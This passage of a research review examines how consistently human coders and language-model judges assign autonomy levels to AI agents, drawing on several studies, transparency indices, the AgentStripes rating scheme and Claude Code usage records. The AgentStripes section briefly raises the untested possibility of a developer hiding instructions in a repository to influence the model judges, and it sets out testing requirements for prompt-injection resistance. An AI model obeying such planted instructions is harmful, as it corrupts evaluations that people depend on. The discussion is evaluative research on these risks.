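The example also shows that a single score can greatly change the kappa for actions. If one rater changed one score from "higher" to "middle", so that all three agreed on one of the middle-level applications, kappa would double from 0.30 to 0.60. Resolving one disagreement about orchestration would raise the kappa for orchestration only from 0.67 to about 0.78.

The 0.30 still deserves some weight because, in the example, the raters never all agree that an application has a limited action scope, which a buyer looking for a restricted agent would need them to recognize. The sample has only two such applications, so the pilot can't establish how well raters recognize them. A better test would include more applications that can only talk or use a few fixed tools.

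Observability looks like the more serious problem. Its estimated raw agreement is the lowest of the five, and its consensus scores are split evenly between two levels, so uneven prevalence doesn't explain the low agreement. The raters apparently struggled to tell logs from dashboards, and a clearer rule might help.

### Research agents coded by a second person

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded systems that carry out parts of scientific research, such as proposing hypotheses or running experiments. Most of these systems are research prototypes, but the coders had to assign them an autonomy level, as they would for a product.

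An L0 system only assists, and an L1 system can search and write code while a human directs the work. An L2 system completes one bounded stage of research by itself, an L3 system chains several stages together, and an L4 system uses its results to decide the next step. Ding and colleagues reserve L5 for open-ended research and rate no system at that level.

One coder read the full text of each paper. An independent second coder then rated a random sample of ten systems without seeing the first coder's answers. For 90% of these systems, the two coders agreed on which materials the developers had released. Agreement was 60% on how the developers had checked the novelty of their results, and also 60% on whether they had disclosed how they selected those results. The coders agreed on autonomy level for only 50% of the systems.

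Some of that 50% agreement would have occurred by chance. Nine of the 24 runnable systems in the full collection are at L4. If both coders used L4 at that rate and otherwise used only L2 and L3, they would match by chance on at least 34% of systems, and kappa would be no higher than about 0.25. This limit is rough, since the ten sampled systems may have had a different mix of levels.

The second coder read only the abstracts, which makes the result hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues say the comparison measures how repeatably people can label the systems, but two coders can understand a rubric the same way and still choose different levels if one has read much less. A coder may read in an abstract that a system "automates research" without learning whether the system's results determine its next experiment, which is the difference between L3 and L4.

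The 90% agreement on released materials is puzzling for the same reason. Ding and colleagues say that abstracts rarely mention released code, so the second coder should have had trouble with this question. Perhaps the answers were easy to guess, since 83% of the runnable systems come with code. Both agreement figures are also very uncertain because they are based on ten systems, with 95% intervals of about 19% to 81% for autonomy and 55% to nearly 100% for released materials.

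The definition of the levels may also have contributed to the disagreement. Ding and colleagues derive them from five characteristics: who chooses the next action, who judges the results, whether the system acts without approval at each step, whether it revises its hypotheses, and whether its developers disclose what happened. A system can be high on one and low on another. CAMEO, a materials-research system, gets L4 because physical measurements determine its next experiment, although the coding also lists human input at every step. A coder who gives more weight to the human input could reasonably choose a lower level. Ding and colleagues treat the levels as coarse labels and don't rely on them for fine comparisons.

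### Experts rating work tasks

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, used a much larger set of items, but these were work tasks, not AI systems. They took 844 tasks from a US government database of occupations. One task for credit analysts, for example, is to analyze financial statements and determine the risk of lending money.

Fifty-two AI experts, all researchers or practitioners with experience of building language models or agents, rated tasks on the Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1 (no human involvement) to H5 (continuous involvement). At least two experts independently rated each task. They rated the level of human agency feasible with current technology and, separately, how far AI could automate the task. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.511 for the feasible level of human agency and 0.539 for automation.

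Both values are modest, and the first may overstate how well independent experts agree. Shao and colleagues used additional reviews to keep the standard deviation of each task's ratings at or below 1. They don't say whether they calculated alpha before or after these reviews. If they calculated it afterward, the reviews had already removed the largest disagreements.

The paper also doesn't specify which formula was used for the standard deviation, which affects how strict the limit was. Two experts could differ by at most one level under the usual sample formula, but by two under the population formula. Adding a rating can also bring a set within the limit even if no one changes their mind. Ratings of H2 and H4 have a sample standard deviation of 1.41, but adding an H3 lowers it to exactly 1, which meets the limit.

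An alpha near 0.5 can result from small disagreements. If all the ratings were H2 or H3, in equal numbers, an alpha of 0.51 would mean that the experts differed by one level on about a quarter of the tasks. Averaging two experts' ratings would raise the reliability to about 0.68, by the Spearman–Brown formula. That may be enough to compare groups of tasks, but the average would still be weak evidence about any single task.

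In the same study, Shao and colleagues found much lower agreement when they asked 1,500 workers how much they wanted AI to automate their own tasks, a question with no shared answer. After adjusting for the workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only 5% of the variation in the answers. Two accountants can disagree about a task without either making a coding error, because one may enjoy work that the other hates.

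Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis on 238 tasks for which the workers' answers varied little and differed clearly from the overall average. In this subset, differences between tasks accounted for about 40% of the variation. Some increase was inevitable, because they had selected the tasks partly for low disagreement. Researchers who measure agreement only on the products that are easiest to classify would similarly overstate it.

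### Developers' limits on AI autonomy

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, report far higher agreement. They surveyed professional developers at Microsoft about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and which parts they didn't want it to handle. The 448 developers in the final sample gave 1,535 responses about particular tasks, such as fixing bugs or mentoring colleagues. The researchers classified each response by the highest level of AI autonomy the developer would accept.

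Their scale also runs from L1 to L5, but its levels differ from Feng and colleagues'. At L1 the AI has no role, and at L2 it makes suggestions. At L3 it can do the work, but the result takes effect only after the developer approves it. At L4 it decides and acts by default, though the developer can veto its actions, and at L5 it works with minimal human involvement. A travel agent that stops for approval before it pays would be L3 on this scale and L4 on Feng and colleagues'.

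Choudhuri and colleagues wrote an algorithm that assigns an autonomy level to an answer. It runs a fixed series of tests, starting with the lowest level, and stops at the first match. The tests use lists of words and phrases that signal, for example, refusal, approval or a veto. One developer was happy for AI to take over code review if a human had to check the result. This answer contains signs of both AI action and human approval, but the algorithm tests for approval earlier, so it assigns L3. When an answer falls between two levels, the algorithm can assign a boundary label such as L3–L4.

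Three language models from different companies applied the algorithm separately, and the researchers kept the label that at least two models chose. To check the results, two researchers independently recoded the answers in a random sample of 67 response sets. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.94 between the two researchers, and 0.95 and 0.92 between each of them and the models' majority label. The headline alpha of 0.93 was calculated with the models' majority label as a third rater, so it doesn't measure agreement among three people.

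Some features of the check probably raised these values. Quadratic weights give nearly full credit when coders choose adjacent levels. Choudhuri and colleagues also finalized the word lists using all the responses, including those the two researchers later recoded. One of the two had no part in developing the algorithm and didn't see the lists during development. This was a useful safeguard, but new responses would have been a harder test. For *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), two people coded conversations with an AI system. They revised their rules after a practice round of 40 items and then measured agreement on new ones.

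### Why the survey answers were easier to code

The results aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different statistics and different mixes of easy and hard items. Even so, the gap between alphas of 0.511 and 0.93 is large enough to matter.

| Study | What people rated | What they had to go on | Agreement on autonomy or human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhuri and colleagues | Developers' limits on AI | The developers' written answers | Alpha 0.93, including the models' label |
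| Cihon and colleagues | Ten open-source applications | Source code | Fleiss' kappa 0.64 overall, 0.30 to 0.67 by attribute |
| Shao and colleagues | 844 work tasks | A short task description and their own expertise | Alpha 0.511 |
| Ding and colleagues | Ten research agents | The full paper for one coder, the abstract for the other | 50% raw agreement |

The main reason is that the people coding the survey answers had to classify a text, while the experts rating tasks had to make a judgment about the world. If a developer writes that AI must ask before changing any code, both coders see the relevant evidence on the page, and neither has to decide whether the request is sensible or whether current AI could comply.

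An expert who reads the credit analyst's task has to imagine the AI system, the bank's records and an acceptable rate of mistakes. One expert might picture a simple consumer loan and choose H2, while another pictures a loan to a struggling company and chooses H4. They could agree completely about what AI can do and still give different ratings. A more detailed task description might solve this problem, but more training on the scale wouldn't.

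Choudhuri and colleagues also had a rule for answers that supported two levels. The order of the tests usually determined which level to choose, and the boundary labels covered many of the remaining cases. Shao and colleagues' experts had short level descriptions and no comparable procedure for deciding between H2 and H3.

Thin evidence was also less of a problem in the survey, because Choudhuri and colleagues excluded 412 people whose answers had no usable content, such as "n/a" or "idk". A catalogue of commercial agents can't leave out an important product just because its help pages are vague, and coders are likely to disagree most about those products.

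Source code is somewhere in between. Like a survey answer, it is a fixed text that every rater can read. A setting such as `human_input_mode` has a value raters can look up, and kappa for that attribute was 0.65. But an application's possible actions may depend on custom tools in another file or on software that isn't in the repository, so raters have to work out what the code would do.

Coders who follow a clear rule can agree on an answer that is still doubtful. If a developer wants AI to do a task but mentions neither approval nor a veto, the algorithm assigns L3–L4. In their overall results, Choudhuri and colleagues count such boundary cases at the lower level, here L3. Two coders following the rule will agree, even though the developer may have taken approval for granted or may not have wanted it. About 8% of responses received some kind of boundary label. Counting all of them at the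 higher level could reduce the share at or below L3 from 74% to as little as 66%.

People who rate commercial agents face the same trade-off. Coders would probably agree well on whether a help page says the user must approve purchases, but less well on whether the user really controls purchases, which is usually what a buyer or regulator wants to know. One solution is to record the two answers separately, so that disagreement about the product doesn't hide agreement about its documentation.

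### Surgical robots and cars

Researchers have used autonomy levels for cars and medical robots for longer than for AI agents, but agreement figures aren't easy to find there either. Car manufacturers assign the levels themselves, so there is less need for outside coders. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* studies how various stakeholders see the SAE levels, in response to concerns about their clarity. That is useful for finding confusing definitions, but it doesn't measure how often people give the same vehicle the same level.

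Surgical robots are a closer parallel to commercial AI agents because outside researchers rate them from documents. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used summaries from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the websites of manufacturers and distributors to classify 49 robots that the FDA had cleared for sale. They placed 42 robots at Level 1, where the surgeon directly controls every movement, 4 at Level 2 and 3 at Level 3. One researcher screened the records and assessed the documents, and they report no figure for agreement on the levels.

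A second coder would be valuable, but kappa would be hard to interpret because so many of the robots are at Level 1. Two coders who assigned levels at random in the same proportions would agree on about 75% of the robots, so a kappa of 0.60 would require agreement on about 90%.

The few robots above Level 1 are the ones worth checking. A Level 2 robot carries out a preprogrammed task using information from the surgeon. A Level 3 robot proposes plans for the particular patient, and the surgeon chooses or revises one. A Level 4 robot selects the best plan itself and needs only the surgeon's approval. Levels 3 and 4 therefore differ in whether the surgeon chooses the plan or only approves it, much like the consultant and approver levels on Feng and colleagues' scale.

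Two publications assign different autonomy levels to robots that mill bone for joint replacements. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at Level 3. Its software designs a plan for the patient's anatomy, and the robot then prepares the bone while the surgeon supervises. *Surgery 4.0*, a review of operating-room technology, describes the same kind of procedure, in which the surgeon validates a plan and the robot mills the bone under supervision, as a level-4 action. The two publications may define their levels differently, so this comparison doesn't test whether two coders would agree when using the same rubric. According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, to emphasize that none of the systems it has cleared are autonomous.

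## How ratings change with the evidence coders are given

The survey answers that Choudhuri and colleagues coded contained something about approval or control, but people who catalogue commercial agents often have no text to code. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (about 17%) in their catalogue of 30 agents.

Most of the gaps are in the eight fields on safety and evaluation, where 135 of 240 entries (about 56%) are empty, compared with 92 of 1,110 (about 8%) in the other 37 fields. Enterprise platforms lack 66% of the safety information, browser agents 60% and chat applications 44%. Some facts a coder needs to assign an autonomy level are also missing. For many enterprise platforms, the annotators could not tell whether a customer can watch an individual run.

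The developers did little to fill the gaps. On 12 December 2025 the team sent each company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% replied in any form, and substantive comments covered 4 of the 30 agents. The response was better for the first edition, and Staufer and colleagues attribute this to its inclusion of agents from academic groups. Companies that did not reply may have agreed with their entries or may never have read them, so the request was a weak check on most of the catalogue.

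A filled field can also contain very little. Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while the products from Manus and Moonshot AI each have information in one. But two of Claude Code's fields contain the same sentence, which points to a section on misuse in the underlying model's system card. Another lists a known incident, a cyber-espionage campaign. A product with no known incidents might have nothing in that field and so look less well documented. The number of filled fields is therefore a poor guide to a product's safety.

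### How coders can misread silence

Staufer and colleagues distinguish missing information ("None found") from a confirmed absence ("None"). However, their guide for annotators lists "None found", "Not applicable" and "UNSURE" as standard markers, but not "None". The prompt for GPT-5.2, the language model that checked the entries, offers the same three, so the model had no standard way to report that a feature was absent.

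Summaries can also lose the distinction between a practice that is undocumented and one that is absent. Staufer and colleagues write that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, but their evidence is that 21 of the 30 have no documented default, and some of those may disclose it anyway. They are more careful about the five Chinese agents. Only one has a published safety framework, but they note that the other developers may have frameworks they haven't made public.

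Missing information can raise or lower an autonomy score. Suppose a help page says that an agent issues refunds but doesn't mention approval. One coder may reason that the company would advertise an approval step if it had one, and choose L5. Another may think it unlikely that any company would let software send money without approval, and choose L4. The page doesn't settle the question, so both are relying on their beliefs about companies. If the page instead omits that an incoming email can start the agent, both coders will probably score it too low.

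A coder can avoid guessing by recording "L4 to L5, approval unknown", so that the next coder can see the uncertainty and knows what to look for.

### Transparency scores when developers supply the evidence

The closest thing to an experiment on this problem is an index of transparency rather than agency. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are large models such as GPT-4 that underlie many products. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses what it pays the people who prepare its training data. A company gets a point for each indicator that its disclosures satisfy.

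Developers get no points for information they don't publish, which makes sense when the score measures disclosure. The same rule would be a mistake in an autonomy rating, because an agent can act alone whether or not its developer writes about it.

For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers followed a fixed protocol to search the internet for public information about ten companies, then let the companies contest their scores. The average score was 37 out of 100. Six months later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same indicators and thresholds for awarding a point but asked companies to submit reports, and 14 of the 19 contacted did so. The researchers scored the reports, discussed the scores with the companies by email and in meetings, and published the final versions. The average score rose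 to 58.

The change in the list of companies explains little of the rise, because the eight that took part in both editions gained 19 points on average. New disclosures explain much more, since the average report included information on 16.6 indicators that the company had not made public before. Even if every new disclosure earned a point, the companies would still have averaged about 41 without them, close to the first edition's 37. The remaining difference could come from newer models, pages published in the meantime, or pages the first search had missed.

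Changes in score are easiest to interpret for the three companies that the researchers scored on the same model both times. AI21 Labs' score for Jurassic-2 rose from 25 to 75, while OpenAI's score for GPT-4 rose by one point. Meta scored 60 for Llama 2, a gain of at least 6 points, since no company had scored above 54 in the first edition. AI21 could not have changed how it had trained Jurassic-2, so its score tripled mainly because it told the researchers more.

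Some of the new information changed "None found" to "None". For example, several companies clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data. A person searching the web would have found nothing about wages or working conditions, and could not have known that this was because there were no workers.

The comparison is relevant to agent ratings because it shows how much a score can depend on what a developer chooses to write, and how much that varies between companies. It doesn't show whether more disclosure would raise or lower an autonomy score. Extra disclosure can only help a company on the transparency index, but an agent's autonomy score may fall when its developer reveals an approval step and rise when it reveals an automatic trigger.

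### New criteria and lost disclosure in 2025

The next edition is much harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average fell from 58 to about 41, but the researchers had also changed many of the indicators. This was the first edition to do so, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The companies were different too, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI among those scored for the first time. Six of the 13 companies submitted no report, so the researchers gathered the evidence for those six themselves.

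Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell between the two editions:

| Company | Change in score | Wrote its own report in 2024 | Wrote its own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | −5 | Yes | No |
| Google | −6 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | −29 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | −37 | Yes | No |

A missing report can't be the main explanation, because Meta's score fell by 29 points even though it wrote one. The lack of a report may have contributed to Mistral's fall, but Anthropic's score hardly changed, and two companies are too few to estimate the effect.

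Among the 13 companies, those that wrote reports averaged roughly 54 and the others roughly 25, based on group averages published by Wan and colleagues. They conclude that the scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in. But companies willing to write a report were probably more open to begin with, so the gap of nearly 30 points overstates what the report itself adds.

At least some disclosure was lost regardless of the criteria used. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. The overall drop of 17 points combines such losses with the effect of changing the indicators. The researchers could separate the two effects by scoring the 2024 reports again with the 2025 indicators.

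### Thirty agents judged from partial files

The transparency index changed what developers told the scorers. In AgentStripes, a scheme by Naik and colleagues, most of the second ratings instead used a different selection of files from the same published software. Naik and colleagues rated 30 public repositories of AI agents on engineering maturity, meaning how far the developer has built in mechanisms that make an agent reliable, safe and possible to monitor. A mature agent may have high or low autonomy, so the results are not direct evidence about autonomy ratings. The method is similar, though, because the judges applied a rubric to documents and code without running the agents.

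The rating has four steps:

1. A program assembles a dossier of documentation, settings and code from the repository. The dossier holds at most 90,000 characters, with long files cut short, and the program chooses files partly by their names.
2. Three language-model judges read the dossier and rate 40 capabilities from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). One capability, for example, is that a run cannot continue without limit. The judges must quote their evidence, and they must abstain if the relevant code could be in a file they were not shown.
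3. Each capability gets the median rating. If fewer than two judges gave an acceptable rating, it stays unassessed.
4. Fixed rules turn the ratings into a level from 0 to 7 "stripes".

The rules begin with a score. Each rating r earns a credit of (r / 3) × e, where e depends on the strength of the evidence and is 0.5 for documentation and usually 0.7 for code. The overall score S is

S = 100 × Σ(weight × credit) / Σ(weight)

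where the weight is 3, 2 or 1 depending on how much harm a weakness could cause. Every 12.5 points earn a stripe.

Three sets of minimum requirements, called gates, can then limit the level. An agent gets 0 stripes if any of four basic capabilities, such as having instructions for running it, is rated below 1. It gets at most 1 if any of the second gate's six safety capabilities is rated below 2, though one of the six applies only to agents that run code. It gets at most 2 unless somebody has shown the safety behaviours in actual runs. Naik and colleagues relied on documents and code, so no agent in their sample could get more than 2.

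If a capability needed for a gate has not been assessed, the agent gets two levels, one that counts the capability as failed and one that ignores it. Both are reported as a range, with the lower end as the headline level.

Eighteen of the 30 agents received a definite level, 17 at one stripe and one at two. The other 12 were undetermined, and nine of those had a headline of zero, although no agent received a 0 for any basic capability. In all 22 cases where a gate capability went unassessed, the material the judges needed was in the repository but not in their dossier. The typical dossier included 11 files, while the typical agent folder had more than 130. A reader who saw only the headlines would think that nine agents lacked basic capabilities, but those zeros resulted from the judges not seeing the relevant material.

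### Same files and different files

Naik and colleagues had new panels of judges repeat the work. The table compares the results.

| Second panel | Dossier | Alpha for ratings | Levels that matched | Kappa for levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 agents | Same | 0.887 | 27 of 30 | 0.79 |
| 8 agents | Same | 0.879 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| 22 agents | Different for most | 0.812 | 11 of 22 | 0.09 |

When two panels worked from different dossiers, they assigned the same level to 50% of the agents. If they had assigned levels at random, using each level as often as they usually did, they would have matched on about 45%.

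The last comparison changed both the judges and the files. The files more likely caused the differences in level, because none of the eight agents in the second row changed level when only the judges changed. This is not certain, because eight agents is a small sample and the researchers didn't choose them at random.

The comparison of 30 agents is also imperfect, because the two panels may not have seen the same evidence. The second panel could read only the dossier, but the first worked in software that gave it access to files, and nobody can show whether it looked beyond the dossier. The second panel left 53 capabilities unassessed that the first had rated, while the first left 28 unassessed that the second had rated, as one would expect if the second panel had seen less. With identical evidence, the levels might have matched even more often.

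### How ratings can agree when levels do not

One reason is that a small change in a rating can cross a threshold and change an agent's level. Suppose an agent has two stripes because it passes every gate except the one that requires runs. If the judges lower one of its safety capabilities from 2 to 1, its overall score falls by only about one point out of 100, but it drops to one stripe. Nine of the agents with one stripe were at that level because of a low rating on a single safety capability.

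The thresholds affect an agent's headline level much more than the weights do. When Naik and colleagues randomly varied the weights, credits and some other settings 2,000 times, the headline level changed for at most one agent. Lowering the safety threshold from 2 to 1 changed it for 13 of the 30 agents. They chose that threshold by judgment and have not tested it against any measure of harm.

Even so, the paper attributes the 11 mismatches more to missing ratings, which alpha leaves out, than to small changes in ratings. Suppose two panels rate 40 capabilities and give identical ratings for 39. For the other, one panel gives a 2 and the other abstains because its dossier lacks the file that describes the agent's tools. Alpha is a perfect 1, since it covers only the 39 capabilities that both panels rated. But describing the tools is one of the basic capabilities, so the missing rating makes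 the second panel's headline level zero.

The same thing happened in the real data. When the panels used different dossiers, their results differed for 219 combinations of agent and capability. In 116 of these, one panel gave a rating and the other did not. Counting "unassessed" as a separate answer lowers alpha to 0.63. For the gate capabilities, kappa for agreement on whether a rating could be given at all was only 0.29.

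Different evidence can change an agent's safety ratings without changing its level. Naik and colleagues also built new dossiers for nine agents, giving priority to files whose names suggested a safeguard. With the new dossiers, 23 of 54 safety ratings changed, compared with 6 of 54 when two panels read the same dossier, but no agent's level changed. An agent held at one stripe by two weak safety capabilities stays there if only one of them improves.

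On Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, the boundary between L4 and L5 can depend on one approval setting, so a coder who misses the page describing it may give the wrong level while getting every other fact right. Dropping products that one coder couldn't rate hides this kind of disagreement, so reliability studies should count "cannot tell" as an answer.

Agents also tended to score higher when the judges had enough evidence to rate more of their capabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation was still 0.50 for a set of 15 capabilities that the judges could rate in nearly every repository. Careful developers may write both better software and better documentation, or the dossiers may have favoured some agents. Naik and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, and anyone who rates commercial agents from help pages would have the same problem.

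### Language models as coders

Language models make it practical to repeat ratings at this scale. Each panel that rated the full sample produced 3,600 answers, which would take human experts a long time. A program can also check some of the judges' work. It found 99% of the first panel's quotations in the files the judges had cited. In another test, the researchers planted a secret key in a sample file, and the program overruled a judge's answer that the agent protected its secrets well.

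A genuine quotation can still fail to support the rating. Naik and colleagues used no human raters. They have designed a check in which independent people would compare each quotation with its rating, but they haven't carried it out.

Agreement among these judges is weak evidence that they were right, because they all came from one model family and received the same prompt. Nearly all the first panel's answers came from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Three copies of a model that share a misunderstanding will agree on the same wrong answer.

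For example, the final rubric allows a score of at most 1 for a safeguard that the user must switch on, but Naik and colleagues added that rule after the first round of judging and never gave it to the judges. If all three judges rated such a safeguard 2, they agreed on a score that the final rubric doesn't allow.

The judges also disagreed on some important questions despite being so similar. Alpha within the panel was 0.85 overall, but only 0.22 for whether an agent reports its failures and 0.37 for whether it keeps untrusted text apart from its instructions. Both capabilities can hold an agent at one stripe.

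Earlier research gives mixed support for replacing human raters with models. Naik and colleagues cite a study of ten annotation tasks in software engineering in which models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other on some tasks, but much less on others. Models that agreed among themselves were also more likely to agree with people, so agreement within a panel of models is some evidence that its ratings match people's. In other research they cite, models' judgments of whether code was correct only weakly matched test results, and models comparing two candidates often changed their answer when the candidates switched order.

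Choudhuri and colleagues had a stronger design in this respect, since they used models from three companies and checked the result against two human coders. But the models' task was easier because each survey answer was short enough to read in full.

Wan and colleagues gave AI agents the narrower task of finding information about companies. The agents improved the search, but the researchers still reviewed every item by hand. This review protects against misreadings of the pages an agent found, but not against pages it missed. The AgentStripes results suggest that missed pages can matter more.

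The AgentStripes results need independent confirmation. The five authors, who all work at Algen.AI, a company in Bengaluru, both designed the scheme and ran the evaluation. They revised their software three times, and then the rules, after seeing results for the same 30 agents. The revised rule for unassessed capabilities largely accounts for the nine headline levels of zero, since the earlier rules gave none. They disclose all this, call the levels unvalidated and advise against using them for public rankings or for deciding whether to deploy an agent. The finding that levels depend on the dossier is more credible than the levels themselves, partly because it counts against their own method.

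### What developers have reason to write

Developers write most of the evidence that coders read, and two accurate descriptions of the same system can suggest different levels of autonomy.

The catalogue entry for Claude Code contains two accurate descriptions that could lead coders to different ratings. According to its safeguards field, the product is read-only by default and needs the user's explicit approval to edit files or run commands. According to its autonomy field, the product can plan and take many steps without approval in its auto-approve mode. A coder who had only the first description might choose L1 or L2, while one who had only the second might choose L4.

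Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, has described its product's agency in a way that supports its position in a dispute over robots.txt. Many websites use this file to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. Perplexity argues that the file should not bind an assistant that fetches pages for a user, because such assistants "work just like a human assistant". It thus treats the agent as an extension of the person who gave the instruction, whereas Staufer and colleagues rated Comet L4 to L5, as an agent that proceeds by itself.

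The two descriptions are compatible, since an agent can carry out a user's request and still choose all the steps. But a coder who treated Perplexity's argument as a product description might conclude that the user is in charge and rate Comet as less agentic than it is. Amazon has taken the opposite position in the dispute and objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

Browser Use has a commercial reason to emphasize its agent's independence. It markets the agent as able to get past systems that block bots and browse "like a human". A coder can learn from this marketing what the developer wants customers to believe, but not how often the agent succeeds or whether it stops to ask for help.

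What developers say about their systems' behaviour can also differ from what outsiders observe. Perplexity publishes the names its software uses to identify itself to websites, but Cloudflare reported that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers with generic names to get around blocks. Anthropic states that its crawlers respect robots.txt, but some website operators have described behaviour that appeared to ignore their preferences, at least until new rules took effect. These cases concern access to websites rather than autonomy, but they show why coders should look for sources other than the developer.

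Evidence is more often missing than contradictory. Nine of the 30 agents have published results on capability benchmarks, and 25 have no published results from internal safety tests. Staufer and colleagues call this pattern a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general principles but are selective about evidence. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm tested its product's security but gives neither the method nor the results. A company may withhold these details for ordinary reasons, such as protecting its customers, and a blank field doesn't show why they are missing.

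In AgentStripes, a strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation receives a credit of 0.50, while an adequate one that the judges can see in the code receives about 0.47. A developer could therefore gain slightly more credit by describing a strong safeguard than by building an adequate one. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that documenting mechanisms that don't exist can raise a rating, and they warn about approval steps that approve everything by default. They haven't yet tested whether a developer could influence the judges by hiding instructions to them in the repository.

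Public scores can also lead to product improvements. Bommasani and colleagues describe a test of face-recognition systems from three companies that found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. When researchers repeated the test a year later, those three systems had improved considerably, while two systems they had not tested before had large gaps. Because the researchers tested the products themselves, the companies had to change them to get a better result, whereas a company can improve a rating based only on help pages by editing those pages.

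Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. All five companies in their ranking that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finished in the middle. For autonomy, it isn't clear which score a company should want. A high score may attract customers, but it may also attract regulators if legal duties ever depend on it.

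### What documents, code and use each add

Suppose a coder uses Feng and colleagues' levels to rate an agent that pays a company's invoices. The rating can change as the coder sees more evidence.

| Evidence added | What the coder learns | Level chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Sales page | The agent takes invoices from the inbox to payment | L5 |
| Security page | A person approves payments | L4 |
| Code | Approval applies only above €500, and the customer can change the limit | L4 |
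| Ten trial invoices | The agent asks which budget to use when two would fit | L3 |

As with the travel agent's €300 allowance, the spending limit doesn't change the level. But the code shows that the agent pays small invoices by itself, which a buyer would want to know. The trial lowers the level because the agent consults the user about a preference. With ten different invoices, the agent might never have asked, and the coder would then have stayed at L4.

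Documents are the only source for most commercial products and often the best source for what a company intends, but they are weak evidence that a feature works. In AgentStripes, one basic capability is that somebody else can run the agent by following written steps. The judges rated this capability for 27 agents, and for 13 of them the only evidence was documentation, because nobody had tried the steps. If the gates had required evidence from code for every capability except a description of the agent's purpose, 12 of the 30 headline levels would have changed, and the number of agents with zero stripes would have risen from nine to 21.

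Code shows which safeguards are on by default. Six of the seven agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) in the sample failed the safety gate. Three of the six failed only because a safeguard, such as an approval step or a limit on the number of steps, was included but switched off by default. A reader of the documentation could easily have given credit for these safeguards. But there is usually too much code to read, and it can't show what a customer has switched on or off.

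Hands-on use shows whether the approval request actually appears, but it provides little useful evidence unless it is carefully designed. To accept a claim that an agent withstands malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents, Naik and colleagues would require at least 20 attacks, each repeated at least five times, with none succeeding. In their own much more limited trial runs, they tried a scripted model on five repositories, and only one run produced any observation their software could use.

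Seven of the 30 agents in the catalogue, including Codex and Browser Use, have an open-source framework or core program, so researchers could use them to compare these sources directly. One pair of coders could rate the seven from the archived web pages, a second pair from the code, and a third from a fixed set of tasks, all for the same version and settings. If coders agree within each pair but the pairs differ from one another, the evidence is changing the rating. The code could also show when Codex actually stops to ask the user, which would help settle whether it belongs a level below Claude Code.

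## Ratings compared with records of real use

A rating based on help pages or code describes permitted autonomy, which is how far a product's design and settings let it act without a person. Records of use can show exercised autonomy, which is how far it acts without a person in practice. For example, a coding agent might be able to work all night unsupervised even though nearly all its users give it small jobs and read every answer.

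Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed records. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public API, which other developers use to build Claude into their own software.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

On the API, Anthropic can see agents from thousands of customers but cannot reliably link separate requests into a session, so it analysed individual tool calls, such as running one command or sending one email. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is a single product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering.

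To protect privacy, Claude classified the material and grouped similar cases, and the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand to see why a conversation had received a surprising label. The system also dropped any group with too few tool calls or customers, so rare uses don't appear in the results.

For Claude Code, the main measure is the length of a turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The median and nearly every other percentile below the 99th changed little, but the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

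Anthropic says the rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent, tried more ambitious tasks and benefited from product improvements. The figure then fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. A change in who uses a product can therefore change its measured autonomy.

Two other sources give turn lengths for Claude Code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs, and about 69% of those sessions come from Claude Code. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses data from companies that buy Jellyfish's software.

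| Source | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at its peak |
| Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code only | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

All three sources show many short turns and a few very long ones, but their exact figures are hard to compare. Jellyfish Research adds a minute to every turn in its calculation, so its median of one minute is also the lowest possible value. It also found that one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated software checks to finish. Another started up every ten minutes to look at something and produced no output. Both agents ran for a long time without a person but made hardly any decisions.

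A turn can also be short without the agent being less autonomous. Anthropic notes that an agent finishes the same work sooner if it runs on a faster model or splits the job among several sub-agents.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

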